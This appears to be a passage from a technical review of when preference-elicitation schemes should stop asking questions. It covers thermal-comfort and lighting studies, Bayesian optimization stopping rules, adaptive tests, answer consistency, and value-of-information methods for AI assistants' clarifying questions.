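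| 6 | 25.0 | 22.8–26.8 | 4.0 | 10 | Query 10, query budget |

For the first four participants, the reported number of queries is one lower than the rules required, apparently because the paper leaves out the last confirming query. Participant 1, for instance, first tried 24 degrees at query 5, but the rules required a second "satisfied" at query 6. Including those queries raises the average from the reported 7.7 to 8.3.

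The exact number also depends on what "settled" means, which the paper doesn't define. If two settings half a degree apart are close enough to count as settled, participant 4 met the first rule at query 8, as the paper reports, and participant 5 met the second rule at query 7. Stopping there would have saved participant 5 an hour and a half of testing.

Nobody met the separate criterion, because all six credible intervals were at least 1 degree wide. Participant 5 met the second rule just as the budget ran out, when the interval was still 3.2 degrees wide. Participant 3's run ended with an EUI of 0.284, compared with 0.296 after the first answer, so the estimated benefit of trying another temperature had barely fallen.

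Awalgaonkar and colleagues point out that earlier models of personal comfort needed far more data, in one case over 90 answers. But that model learned a person's whole satisfaction profile, which is harder than finding one favourite temperature.

The experiment also didn't independently check the favourite temperatures it found. Participants didn't compare the final temperature with others afterwards, and nobody was assigned random temperatures. The main supporting evidence is that participants were satisfied at the end and often commented favourably, as when participant 4 called 23 degrees "best of all".

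Other comments and answers are harder to interpret. Participant 6 wrote "I like the temperature" at 23.5 degrees while asking for a warmer room. Participant 4 was satisfied at 22 degrees in the first query but later wanted a warmer room at 22.5. Awalgaonkar and colleagues suspect that people left favourable comments partly to stop the temperature from changing again. If the same motive affected the answers, "satisfied" may sometimes have meant that the person wanted the changes to stop. That would be a reasonable request, but weak evidence about which temperature they liked best.

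### What the model learned from "satisfied"

Two of the stopping rules rely on the answer "satisfied", but that answer does not affect the estimate under the response model as printed. The model assigns it a probability of one third at every room temperature.

The published intervals fit this explanation. Participant 5 said "satisfied" eight times, at five temperatures from 21 to 23 degrees, and otherwise asked only for a warmer room at 20 degrees and a cooler one at 23.5. The credible interval for this participant ran from 20.2 to 23.4 degrees. Across all six participants, ten of the twelve interval endpoints are within 0.2 degrees of either the highest temperature at which the person wanted a warmer room or the lowest at which they wanted a cooler one.

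This also helps explain why nobody met the 1-degree criterion. Participant 1 wanted a warmer room at 23.5 degrees, no change at 24, and a cooler room at 24.5. With half-degree steps, answers can't be more precise than this when someone is satisfied at one of the settings. But without the "no change" answer, the other two only place the person's favourite temperature between 23.5 and 24.5 degrees, which is a 1-degree gap. Asking again at 24 degrees couldn't narrow the gap if the person kept giving the same answer.

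An ordered probit model would fix the problem. It assumes that people ask for a change only if the slope they feel, including some random noise, is steeper than a threshold $t$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then at slope $u'$

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid u') = \Phi(t - u') - \Phi(-t - u').$$

With $t = 1$, someone at the peak says "satisfied" 68% of the time, and someone at a slope of 2 says it 16% of the time. One "satisfied" answer therefore favours the peak over the steep slope by about 4 to 1, and two independent ones by about 19 to 1. The scheme could then treat the answers as evidence about utility, instead of using them only to decide when to stop.

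### When someone doesn't mind the temperature

Participants 5 and 6 had the widest intervals, and Awalgaonkar and colleagues concluded that neither had a specific favourite temperature. Both participants' utility functions seemed relatively flat. The researchers suggest relaxing or dropping the single-peak constraint, or asking for comparisons if the room can change temperature quickly enough. These changes might help describe the utility function better, but they can't find a favourite if the person doesn't have one. Someone who doesn't mind whether the room is at 22 or 22.5 degrees would answer a comparison almost at random.

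The scheme may not need to find one. Near its peak $x^*$, a smooth utility function is approximately

$$u(x) \approx u(x^*) - c\,(x - x^*)^2,$$

where $c$ measures how sensitive the person is to temperature. If the scheme recommends the average of its posterior for $x^*$, and that posterior has variance $s^2$, the expected loss is about $c s^2$. Wide uncertainty about the favourite can therefore go with a small loss.

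Participant 6's interval was 3.3 times as wide as participant 2's, so the variance was roughly 11 times as large. If participant 6 was less than one eleventh as sensitive to temperature, participant 6's expected loss was still smaller. An ideal scheme might then stop sooner for participant 6, even though this person's favourite temperature was much less certain. Under the 1-degree criterion, the people who are least sensitive to temperature have to answer the most questions.

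In principle, EUI handles this better, since no temperature is much better than another when the curve is flat. But the model couldn't use participant 5's eight "satisfied" answers as evidence of flatness, and the score never fell below 0.2.

We also can't read a wide credible interval as a range of comfortable temperatures. The paper says participant 5 prefers any temperature from 20 to 23.5 degrees, but those are the two temperatures at which the participant asked for a change. The answers suggest a comfortable range of about 21 to 23 degrees. For participant 6, the paper gives 22.8 to 26.8, but this person wanted a warmer room at 23.5 and was satisfied from 24.5 to 26.5.

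Knowing the range of temperatures a person finds comfortable could be more useful for running a building than knowing their single favourite, because a range leaves room to save energy. Awalgaonkar and colleagues cite a study that compared a fixed setting of 22.5 degrees with choosing the best setting each day. Allowing the setting to vary by 1 degree either way saved 7.5% of energy on average, and allowing 3 degrees saved 16.4%.

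People may accept such changes readily. *Exploration of Intelligent HVAC Operation Strategies for Office Buildings*, a Purdue University dissertation, describes a system that offered energy-saving temperatures as the default. People often accepted the default when they didn't need to be much more comfortable, and their overall satisfaction stayed the same.

### The group's studies of office lighting

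Members of the same group used comparisons to study lighting. In *Design of Experiments for Learning Personalized Visual Preferences of Occupants* (Awalgaonkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), the person spends ten minutes in each lighting condition and then says whether it is better than the previous one, so each condition after the first adds a comparison.

The aim was to learn the whole utility function, so the scheme chose the condition whose probability of being preferred was most uncertain. In simulations of one worker whose favourite light level was 720 lux, this "pure exploration" predicted preferences better than choosing conditions at random on all four of the paper's measures.

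The procedure continues until a stopping criterion is met, but the paper doesn't give one. Instead, the study used a fixed limit of 100 comparisons, which would take a real person about 17 hours.

Xiong, Awalgaonkar and colleagues moved on to experiments with people and concentrated on conditions near each person's favourite (*Efficient learning of personalized visual preferences in daylit offices*, 2020). They combined pure exploration with Thompson sampling, which draws a utility function at random from the posterior and tries the condition with the highest utility under that function. They measured uncertainty about the favourite as the entropy of the probabilities that each condition is the favourite.

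Entropy doesn't depend on the units of utility, because multiplying the utility function by ten leaves the favourite unchanged. But like the 1-degree criterion, it ignores how flat the utility function is. If four light levels are equally likely to be the favourite, the entropy is 2 bits whether the wrong choice would bother the person a lot or go unnoticed.

Xiong reports in *An Adaptive Personalized Daylighting Control Approach for Optimal Visual Satisfaction* that the scheme learned most of 13 people's preferences to an acceptable level of certainty within one day of stable weather. Some people took longer than others, which is a good reason to stop at a set level of certainty rather than after a fixed number of questions, although someone still has to decide how much certainty is acceptable.

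Xiong and colleagues also proposed making the decision to stop reversible. Their algorithm would control the lighting while its estimate of the person's preferences was certain enough, and return to learning when it wasn't. This suits preferences that vary with the weather better than stopping for good. The temperature study had no such mechanism, and its authors suggested repeating the whole procedure each season.

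### Deciding each day whether to ask again

In some of the group's later work on temperature, the system keeps deciding whether to ask, rather than reaching a final stopping point. Lee's *Development of Self-Tuned Indoor Thermal Environments* describes an algorithm that can request feedback at any time but first estimates how valuable the request would be. It also uses comments that people volunteer, and models how likely they are to do so. In simulations, it learned preferences with fewer interruptions. Lee, Karava and colleagues (2020) presented the approach in *A smart and less intrusive feedback request algorithm towards human-centered HVAC operation* (HVAC means heating, ventilation and air conditioning).

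In *Bayesian Methods for Learning and Eliciting Preferences of Occupants in Smart Buildings*, Awalgaonkar also looks for ways to learn from people's ordinary use of the building, such as their adjustments to the controls. This requires no extra effort from them, so learning could continue after the questions stop.

Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, avoided the missing unit by asking for answers in money. Their scheme asks a householder how much they would have to save on electricity to accept, for example, a room one degree warmer for an hour. It can then ask only when the value of the answer is higher than the cost of asking.

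The effort needed to answer a question also varies. In the study's model, questions are harder to answer if the two temperatures are nearly the same, or if the person hasn't recently experienced anything like them. A question about a hot afternoon therefore takes less effort in summer than in winter.

They tested the scheme on simulated households over 1,000 hours, using real weather and electricity prices. The table gives the average benefit to the household after subtracting the cost of heating, cooling and questions. The discounted figures give more weight to earlier hours.

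| When the system asks | Total benefit | Discounted benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Never, and leaves heating and cooling off | $514 | $57.3 |
| Every hour | $664 | $48.0 |
| Every hour until it has asked 200 questions | $861 | $55.0 |
| Only when the expected value exceeds the cost | $892 | $64.6 |
| Never, but already knows the preferences | $1,248 | $124.6 |

Asking every hour was much worse than stopping after 200 questions. The value-based rule did only slightly better than the fixed limit in total benefit. Its advantage was clearer in discounted benefit, because it asked fewer questions at the beginning. It still asked about 180 questions on average, and no real person answered them.

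A second simulation shows a drawback of stopping permanently. The households had 500 hours of winter weather, then 500 of summer, then the same winter weather again. The value-based scheme asked more questions when summer arrived, because it had little data on what people wanted in hot weather. When winter returned, it already had a good model of their preferences, and its questions didn't increase again. The systems with a fixed limit of 250 questions had used them all by the time summer began, so they had to rely on what they had learned in winter.

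## Do stable estimates and repeated answers show that enough has been learned?

Stopping rules based on convergence, like those in the office-temperature study, are attractive because nobody has to put a value on a bad recommendation or on a minute of someone's time. But an estimate can stop changing for several reasons, only one of which is that the answers have provided enough information.

### Six signs of convergence

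| Signal | What it measures | Unit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimated optimum stays the same | Whether recent answers changed the recommendation | Number of queries | The queries may have been unable to change it |
| The credible interval for the favourite is narrow | Uncertainty about where the favourite lies | The options' own unit, such as degrees | It stays wide for someone who doesn't mind, and is too narrow if the response model is wrong |
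| One option is very probably the best | The chance that the recommendation is exactly right | Probability | It ignores how much a wrong choice would cost |
| The acquisition value is small | The expected benefit of the next query | Utility or bits | Several queries together may still be worthwhile |
| Few utility functions remain possible | How much the answers have ruled out | Volume or width of the remaining set | One mistaken answer can rule out the true function |
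| The answers have settled | Whether the person repeats themselves | Number of answers | The person may be answering from habit or want to finish |

Only the acquisition value can be in units of utility, and none of the six directly measures the expected loss. Suppose one user is equally likely to prefer 22 or 22.5 degrees and would lose 0.01 in utility from the wrong choice. A second user, with the three-setting thermostat, is 95% likely to be the cool type and 5% likely to be the warm type. A rule that waits until one option is 95% likely to be best would keep questioning the first user and stop with the second, even though the expected loss is 0.005 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

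Probability is a better guide when all mistakes are equally bad. Naghshvar and colleagues stop when one function from a finite list has posterior probability at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error rate. They say this rule may be suboptimal, because an ideal rule only has to keep the average error rate at $\epsilon$ and could stop early on difficult cases.

However, they prove a limit on how many questions the ideal rule could save. With a permitted error rate of 1%, it needs on average at least 90% as many questions as the best scheme that stops at a posterior probability of 90%. Their formula for the number of questions implies that raising that threshold to 99% adds only about one question if 10% of answers are wrong. The result assumes that we know how often answers are wrong and that mistakes are independent, even when the same question is repeated.

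### When the questions are redundant

Suppose the three types of thermostat user are equally likely and answer truthfully. The user's first question is "21 or 23?" and they answer "23", so they must be the middle or the warm type. They then get the same question twice more and give the same answer.

The estimated optimum has been 23 degrees throughout, and the user has given the same answer three times in a row. A stopping rule based on either signal would end the questions here. But there is still a 50% chance that the user is the warm type, and the expected loss is still 0.2. Asking "23 or 25?" would reduce that loss to zero.

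Different questions can also be redundant. If the thermostat also had a 20-degree setting and everyone's utility had a single peak, anyone who preferred 23 to 21 would also prefer 21 to 20 and 23 to 20. Asking about those last two pairs would add nothing to the estimate, even though both answers would fit it perfectly. A strong prior can also keep an estimate stable, as it did when 90% of thermostat users were cool types.

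One remedy is to count a question towards convergence only if at least one possible answer would have changed the recommendation. In the example, "23 or 25?" would count and the repeated question wouldn't. If answers are unreliable, the scheme may have to apply this test to several answers together.

Even useful data can leave an estimate unchanged for a while. In *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, Mohr and van Rijn (2022) note that a learning curve (a plot of a model's performance against the amount of data or training) can level off temporarily and then improve again. They also distinguish the point where performance has almost reached its limit from the point where more data is no longer worth collecting. The second point can come much earlier, so waiting for convergence can also mean asking too many questions.

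### Stopping a search that doesn't involve people

Researchers have compared stopping rules most thoroughly in Bayesian optimization, where a program searches for the best setting of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, propose stopping when no untried setting $x$ has an expected improvement greater than the cost of testing it:

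$$EI(x) \le c(x) \quad \text{for every untried } x.$$

The rule comes from the Pandora's box problem, which Weitzman solved in 1979. Each box contains an unknown prize and costs something to open. A box's fair value is the size of the prize already in hand at which the expected improvement from opening the box equals its cost. If a box contains a prize of 1 or nothing, with equal probability, and costs 0.1 to open, its fair value $g$ satisfies $0.5(1-g) = 0.1$, so $g = 0.8$. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of fair value and stop when the best prize so far is at least as large as every remaining fair value.

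Looking one step ahead is enough here because opening a box reveals its prize exactly and provides no information about the others. An answer to a preference query doesn't reveal an option's utility exactly, and it can provide information about other options, which is why one-step look-ahead could stop too early with the thermostat.

In Bayesian optimization, too, one test gives information about similar settings. Xie and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. If the search also chooses its tests by comparing expected improvement with cost, then on average the remaining loss plus the cost of testing is no higher than if the search had stopped after its first test.

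Each experiment was repeated with 50 random seeds. Some experiments used randomly generated functions, and others used recorded results from training neural networks with different settings. For six of the training datasets, the table shows how many of 100 runs were still going at the limit of 200 tests.

| The search stops when | Runs that reached the limit, out of 600 |
|---|---|
| No expected improvement exceeds its cost (the new rule) | 16 |
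| The best result has stayed the same for five tests | 0 |
| Improvement over five tests is under 1% of the interquartile range of all results | 0 |
| Expected improvement per unit of cost is under 1% of its early median | 91 |
| The loss is below a small tolerance with 95% confidence | 65 |
| The estimated change in expected loss is under 1% or 10% of its early median | 417 |
| The gap between upper and lower confidence bounds is under 0.01 | 585 |

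The rule based on confidence bounds hardly ever stopped. The new rule usually did, but only with a compatible acquisition function, the method the search uses to choose its tests. With either of two common acquisition functions that ignore cost, the new rule failed to stop in 557 of 600 runs. A stopping rule that works with one acquisition function may therefore fail with another.

The new rule could also stop too early. In one run with eight settings to adjust, an imprecise calculation briefly pushed the score below the threshold, and the search stopped after 24 tests with a combined loss and cost of 4.04. Averaging the score over 20 tests postponed stopping until test 119 and reduced the total to 2.78. Xie and colleagues also prevented every rule from stopping during an initial period (20 tests in the main experiments), but few people would answer a minimum of 20 questions.

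Simple convergence rules did surprisingly well. On two of the three image datasets used to compare neural network designs, the two rules based only on recent results had a lower average total of loss and cost than the new rule. On the other benchmark, with 35 datasets, the new rule ranked in the top three of the seven rules on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on how the search chose its tests and how much those tests cost.

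The new rule tended to do worse on datasets where the settings that looked best during the search weren't the best in the final test. On the 14 datasets where it ranked below third at one cost level, the 20 best settings in the search and the 20 best in the final test overlapped by 36% on average, compared with 84% on the other 21 datasets. A similar problem would arise if someone's answers to hypothetical questions didn't match what they would like in practice.

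These experiments measured the objective directly and almost without noise, rather than by questioning people. Testing a setting shows how good it is, whereas a person's comparison shows only which option they say is better. The time spent testing was also easy to weigh against the gain, because a company can decide how many seconds of computing an extra percentage point of accuracy is worth. The results therefore support checking whether a stopping rule suits the acquisition function, but they don't establish how many unchanged recommendations are enough for a person.

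### Is the estimate accurate, or are the questions poor?

Computerised adaptive tests choose each question based on the person's earlier answers. They estimate a trait, such as anxiety, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 in a reference population. They usually stop when the standard error of the estimate falls below a threshold.

The last gains in precision take many more questions. In *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Problematic Mobile Phone Use*, a stopping threshold of 0.5 took an average of 4.1 questions, 0.4 took 6.9 and 0.3 took 14.3. The correlation with the score from the full set of questions rose only from 0.93 to 0.95 and then 0.97.

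Some people never reach the threshold because too few questions suit them. *EuleApp©* describes a test of early literacy that would have needed all 177 of its questions in about 10% of cases. The test therefore relaxes its threshold after 49 questions. After 60, it also stops if the standard errors have hardly changed over the last ten.

Luijten, Schalet and colleagues studied this second kind of rule in *Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing* (2025). They used more than 3,000 sets of recorded answers for each of two tests, mostly from Dutch children and adolescents. Each test originally asked four to 12 questions, stopping within that range once the standard error fell to 0.32. Luijten and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the tests had also stopped when the latest question reduced the standard error by less than a set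 amount.

| Test | Smallest reduction that justified continuing | Average number of questions | Average standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | None required | 10.0 | 0.36 |
| Anxiety | 0.010 | 7.8 | 0.38 |
| Anxiety | 0.027 | 5.6 | 0.42 |
| Depressive symptoms | None required | 8.1 | 0.38 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.010 | 5.5 | 0.40 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.024 | 4.8 | 0.42 |

On average, the extra rule saved many questions with little loss of accuracy. But even with the smallest threshold, children who reported no symptoms answered only seven questions on the anxiety test and five on the depression test, down from 12. Their scores changed by more than 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, where a change of 2 to 3 points can be clinically meaningful. At the higher thresholds, these children answered only four questions, and their standard errors were above 0.6.

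The rule stopped early for them because the remaining questions were uninformative, even though their scores were still uncertain. This may be acceptable in a test meant to find children who need help. An elicitation scheme that stops for the same reason should treat its recommendation as less certain or look for better questions.

The benefit of another question also varies between people. In *A Computerized Adaptive Test for the Knowledge of Effective Parenting Test–Internalizing Module*, an eleventh question reduced the standard error by more than 0.01 for 65% of the respondents who needed one. A sixteenth question did so for 11% of those who needed one. A fixed limit of 15 questions would therefore have made most people's estimates only slightly less precise, but some people would still have benefited from continuing.

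An estimate that reaches the precision threshold once may not stay precise. *Working mechanism of a multidimensional computerized adaptive test for fatigue* describes a test that measured several aspects of fatigue at once. For one patient, the standard error fell to a satisfactory level, then rose after more answers. Requiring the threshold to hold for several questions would guard against this but make the test longer.

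### How consistently do people answer?

People often contradict themselves when the options are close in value. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, each participant repeated one choice from near the end of a search for their point of indifference, and 70.8% gave the same answer. *Ambiguity preferences for health* found 76% agreement in a similar check. Yet the values that the second study estimated from people's choices correlated at 0.92 to 0.93 between the first and second attempts. So people can contradict themselves often near indifference without much effect on the estimated utilities.

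Agreement can be lower on complicated questions. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* asked participants to choose between two packages of care or reject both. When shown the same options again, participants made the same choice only 57.9% of the time, although the proportion choosing each package barely changed. A stable average across many people is therefore poor evidence that any one person's answers are stable.

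*Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast for complete utility functions for health. The study analysed answers from 220 people in Germany who took the same survey twice, two weeks apart. The survey covered nine aspects of health and wellbeing, such as pain and loneliness.

Only 42% chose the same aspect as the most important both times. The researchers also ranked all the possible health states by each person's utilities from each survey, and the correlation between a person's two rankings was just 0.26. Group averages, however, hardly changed. The most stable individual answers came from comparing the worst health state with being dead, which 83% answered the same way both times.

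Some participants' health may have changed between sessions, and some tasks were difficult. But the analysis left out people who gave more than two illogical answers, which probably made the answers look more consistent overall. A scheme could reach a very narrow credible interval in one session and still produce a different estimate two weeks later. Asking more questions in the first session would make that session's estimate more precise but wouldn't prevent it from changing later.

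A stable choice doesn't imply a stable strength of preference either. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 47 of 48 people gave the same answer when asked again whether they would want a test. Of the 42 who gave a valid willingness-to-pay amount both times, only 14 gave the same amount.

Inattention accounts for some inconsistency. In Moolla and colleagues' study, 24 of the 220 participants reported a different level of education the second time, which the researchers attributed mainly to carelessness. Fatigue could make this worse in a long session. It could also make answers look more consistent, because a tired person who always picks the first option will repeat every answer if the options stay in the same order.

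Order can affect answers even when people pay attention. *Ambiguity preferences for health* found some evidence that the second attempt produced slightly higher values than the first when the probabilities were unknown. If answers drift like this during an interview, the estimate depends partly on when each question comes up.

People may also form preferences while answering the questions and then stick to them. *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* reports experiments that tried to make people choose certain items more often by training them to respond to a cue shown with those items. In one experiment with snacks, people who had chosen a trained snack both times in the first session chose it 80% of the time in a later session, compared with 24% for those who had never chosen it. Some of this consistency may come from tastes that people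 already had. But choices can stay consistent after a procedure designed to change them, so consistency alone can't show that a preference existed before the questions.

### How much do two equal answers prove?

Suppose a person with a real preference picks the option they like less with probability $e$. If their mistakes are independent, two answers to the same question agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

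The 70.8% agreement in *Experience and rationality under risk* corresponds to an error rate of about 18%. Someone with no preference who chooses at random gives the same answer twice 50% of the time, so two matching answers are only 1.4 times as likely from someone with a preference. The table shows how repeated answers should change our view if we start out thinking that the person is equally likely to have a preference or not.

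| Equal answers in a row | Probability if the person has a preference | Probability if they choose at random | Updated probability of a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 79% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 96% |

When a person chooses the same option twice, there is only a 56% chance that they prefer it. If we already knew that they had a preference, the chance would be 96%. Two matching answers are therefore weak evidence that the person has a preference, even though they are good evidence of which option the person prefers if they do have one.

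Both figures assume that mistakes are independent. If the person misread the question both times, or remembers what they said before, the second answer may add no information. In that case, the chance that they named the right option stays at 82%, even if we know that they have a preference.

Two "satisfied" answers about a room are also weak evidence that it is at the person's favourite temperature. Under the ordered probit model described earlier, someone says "satisfied" 68% of the time at their favourite temperature and 62% of the time at a nearby one where the slope of their utility function is 0.5. Two such answers are therefore only 1.2 times as likely at the favourite temperature as at the nearby one. They can rule out a very uncomfortable room but can't locate the favourite precisely.

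### What can re-asking an earlier question detect?

Repeated questions can help estimate how often a person makes mistakes, but a few repeats aren't enough. Someone with an 18% error rate has more than a one-in-six chance of giving matching answers on all five repeated questions, and would then look perfectly reliable. One contradiction isn't conclusive either. In the example with equal starting probabilities, it raises the probability from 50% to 63% that the person is choosing at random.

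Asking the same question more times can distinguish carelessness from indifference. *Differentiating Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing* asked people to choose between pairs of colours four times. They gave the same answer all four times for about seven pairs in ten, compared with one in eight if they had chosen at random. Either an error rate of about 8.5% on every pair, or firm preferences on about two thirds of the pairs and random choices on the rest, would explain this result.

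The two explanations predict different patterns among the inconsistent pairs. If the person makes occasional mistakes, about 88% of these pairs should split three to one, because the person slipped once. If the person chooses at random, only 57% should, and the rest should split two to two. Asking each question only twice would not reveal this difference.

Few people would tolerate four repetitions of every question, so a scheme should repeat only the most useful ones. These are the questions whose answers affect the recommendation and whose options differ clearly in estimated utility. Contradictory answers to such a question may reveal a serious mistake, whereas contradictions are expected when two options are nearly equal, and they do little harm.

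Repeating an early question near the end can show that the person's preferences have changed or that they are getting tired. Swapping the order of the options can reveal someone who always picks the first. If the person remembers the original question, a different question can test consistency instead. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

None of these checks detects a bias that affects every answer in the same way. In the vaccination experiment, where the wording reversed the majority's choice, a person could give the same answer every time they were asked the same version. Rewording the question would reveal the conflict, but the scheme would still have to find out which answer, if either, reflects what the person wants.

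## How should an AI assistant decide when to stop asking and act?

Most of the schemes described so far end with a recommendation that the person can turn down. An AI assistant may instead send the email, book the flight or cook the meal, and some of these actions are hard to undo. Requests also arrive in ordinary language, so nobody can list every possible intention, question and action in advance. But people can often correct an action once they see it, so the assistant can learn from corrections as well as from answers.

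### A game with a shared reward

An assistance game is a model with two players, a person and an assistant, who receive the same reward. Only the person knows what the reward depends on. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, adapt the model to conversations. The person has a hidden intent $\theta$, such as a breakfast without dairy, and opens with a request that reveals only part of it. The two then take turns, and at the end both receive

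$$G(s, \theta) - \text{costs},$$

where $G(s, \theta)$ measures how well the final result $s$ fits the intent. The costs cover reading questions, writing answers and dealing with wrong actions.

The assistant therefore has no goal separate from the person's. It asks a question only if it expects the answer to help the person more than answering would bother them. If we fix a model of how the person responds, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the kind of hidden-state problem that Boutilier used for elicitation. Solving it exactly is again impractical.

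### How REVOIR chooses

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, runs on an existing language model without further training. Each turn has five steps:

1. The language model writes several guesses about the person's intent and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing the scores by their total gives the weights $w_n$.
2. It drafts an action and scores how well that action would satisfy each guess. The weighted average, minus the cost of the action, is the value of acting now.
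3. It writes several candidate questions. For each question $q$ and each guess $n$, it simulates the answer $r_n$ that a person with that intent would give.
4. After each simulated answer, it revises the weights, drafts a new action and scores it.
5. It asks the best question if asking is worth more than acting. Otherwise, it acts.

The value of asking is

$$V_{\text{ask}} = \max_q \sum_n w_n \bigl[V_{\text{act}}(q, r_n) - c(q) - c(r_n)\bigr],$$

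where $V_{\text{act}}(q, r_n)$ is the value of acting after that answer, and $c(q)$ and $c(r_n)$ are the costs of the question and the answer. This is the ideal cost-based rule cut down to one question of look-ahead. BED-LLM also uses a language model's guesses and predicted answers, but it scores questions by information gain.

The user can set the penalties for asking. In one set of tests, the user specified how many words they were willing to read and write per message. If they were willing to read 100 words, a shorter question carried no penalty, and the penalty then rose steadily to 1 at 200 words. Results were also scored from 0 to 1, so the penalty for a 150-word question was 0.5, as much as the difference between a fully correct answer and a half-correct one.

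### Two questions before cooking

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette in a kitchen with more than 230 objects. Each simulated person had hidden preferences, like wanting non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the percentage of these preferences that the finished meal satisfied.

The table lists people whose profiles were available for training or as examples separately from people who were new to the system. All the methods used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B.

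| Method | Familiar people | New people | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Policy trained to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of people's preferences | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Knows every preference from the start | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the trained policy and asked about a fifth as many questions. The comparison on new people is fairer, because REVOIR's examples included the familiar people's own profiles.

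The decision rule only partly explains this result. The version in the table kept a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same rule but guessed at whole sets of preferences, and without examples it satisfied only 35.0% of preferences for familiar people, about the same as simple prompting. The examples added about another 7 points, much as knowing what earlier users wanted helped CAPE.

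REVOIR may also have stopped too early. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so an expected gain of 0.05 percentage points would have justified another. It usually stopped after two questions, although knowing every preference would probably have improved the meal further. Looking only one question ahead could cause this, as it did with the thermostat, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list it as a limitation.

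### When a correction is cheaper than a question

Suppose an assistant's first attempt is right with probability $p$, a question costs $c$ and a correction costs $k$. The right result is worth 1, and either a question or a correction is enough to reach it. Asking first is worth $1 - c$ and acting first is worth $1 - (1-p)k$, so the assistant should act first if

$$(1 - p)\,k < c.$$

If an assistant drafting an email is 50% sure of the tone the user wants, it can ask first or write a draft and correct it if needed. If an email in the right tone has a value of 1, a question subtracts 0.1 and a correction subtracts 0.15, then acting first has an expected value of 0.925 and asking first has a value of 0.9. But if the assistant sends the email immediately and a wrong tone makes it worthless, acting first has an expected value of only 0.5.

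REVOIR makes this comparison by simulating corrections as well as answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on 380 ambiguous requests, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. They ran the test once treating the assistant's first answer as final and once letting a simulated user correct it. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with correctness scored from 0 to 1.

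| Method | Questions, first answer final | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Correctness, first answer final | Correctness, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.1 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

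When users could correct it, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. This reduced the total number of questions and corrections from 5.6 to 3.9 with the largest budget, but the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, with the smallest. Correctness hardly differed between the methods, so with this model REVOIR's main advantage was that it bothered the user less.

An assistant can also avoid asking a question by answering several versions of the request at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film, and its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise length, which favours this approach. Answering several versions doesn't help when the assistant has to choose one option, such as which flight to book.

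### The measurement problem comes back

REVOIR uses a language model to score every result between 0 and 1, but these scores don't solve the problem of measuring the loss. A rise from 0.5 to 0.6 may be worth more to one user than to another, and it may not be worth reading 10 extra words. Whoever sets the word budget still has to decide how much extra reading an improvement in quality is worth.

The simulated users were language models too. To check them, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine members of a university to read conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The simulated users and the people agreed in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed much less about which answers were bad. The simulated users rejected 18 answers and the people rejected 15, but only eight answers were rejected by both.

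The annotators also compared pairs of answers. They had no preference in 39 of 96 pairs, and in the rest they agreed with the language model's ranking 72% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the scores reflect quality, but it doesn't show whether REVOIR stopped when a real user would have wanted it to.

### Training a model to recognise when it knows enough

An assistant could also learn when to stop from examples, without calculating the value of each question. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated medical interviews. They looked for points where one question and its answer raised a diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50 percentage points. They replaced that last exchange with a less useful one, which left the success rate below 30%. The original conversation became an example of when to stop, and the altered one an example of when to continue.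 GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each.

The pairs matter because conversations tend to be long by the time the model should stop asking. A model trained on ordinary examples learned to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. Training on the pairs made the model more likely to stop just after a decisive answer. The full method diagnosed more cases correctly than asking a fixed number of questions, though its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which weren't in the training data.

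The explanations improved results in the main test, but on 102 matched conversations the model made the right decision 66% of the time with them and 85% without them.

Liu and colleagues tested CaRT on diagnosis and mathematics, where each problem has a known answer, and used that answer to label conversations as complete. Preferences have no such answer, so applying CaRT to them would require people who had already said what they wanted, or a simulation of such people. The labels also reflect only the chance of success, so they don't show when a likely improvement is too small to be worth another question.

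### Who loses when the assistant doesn't ask?

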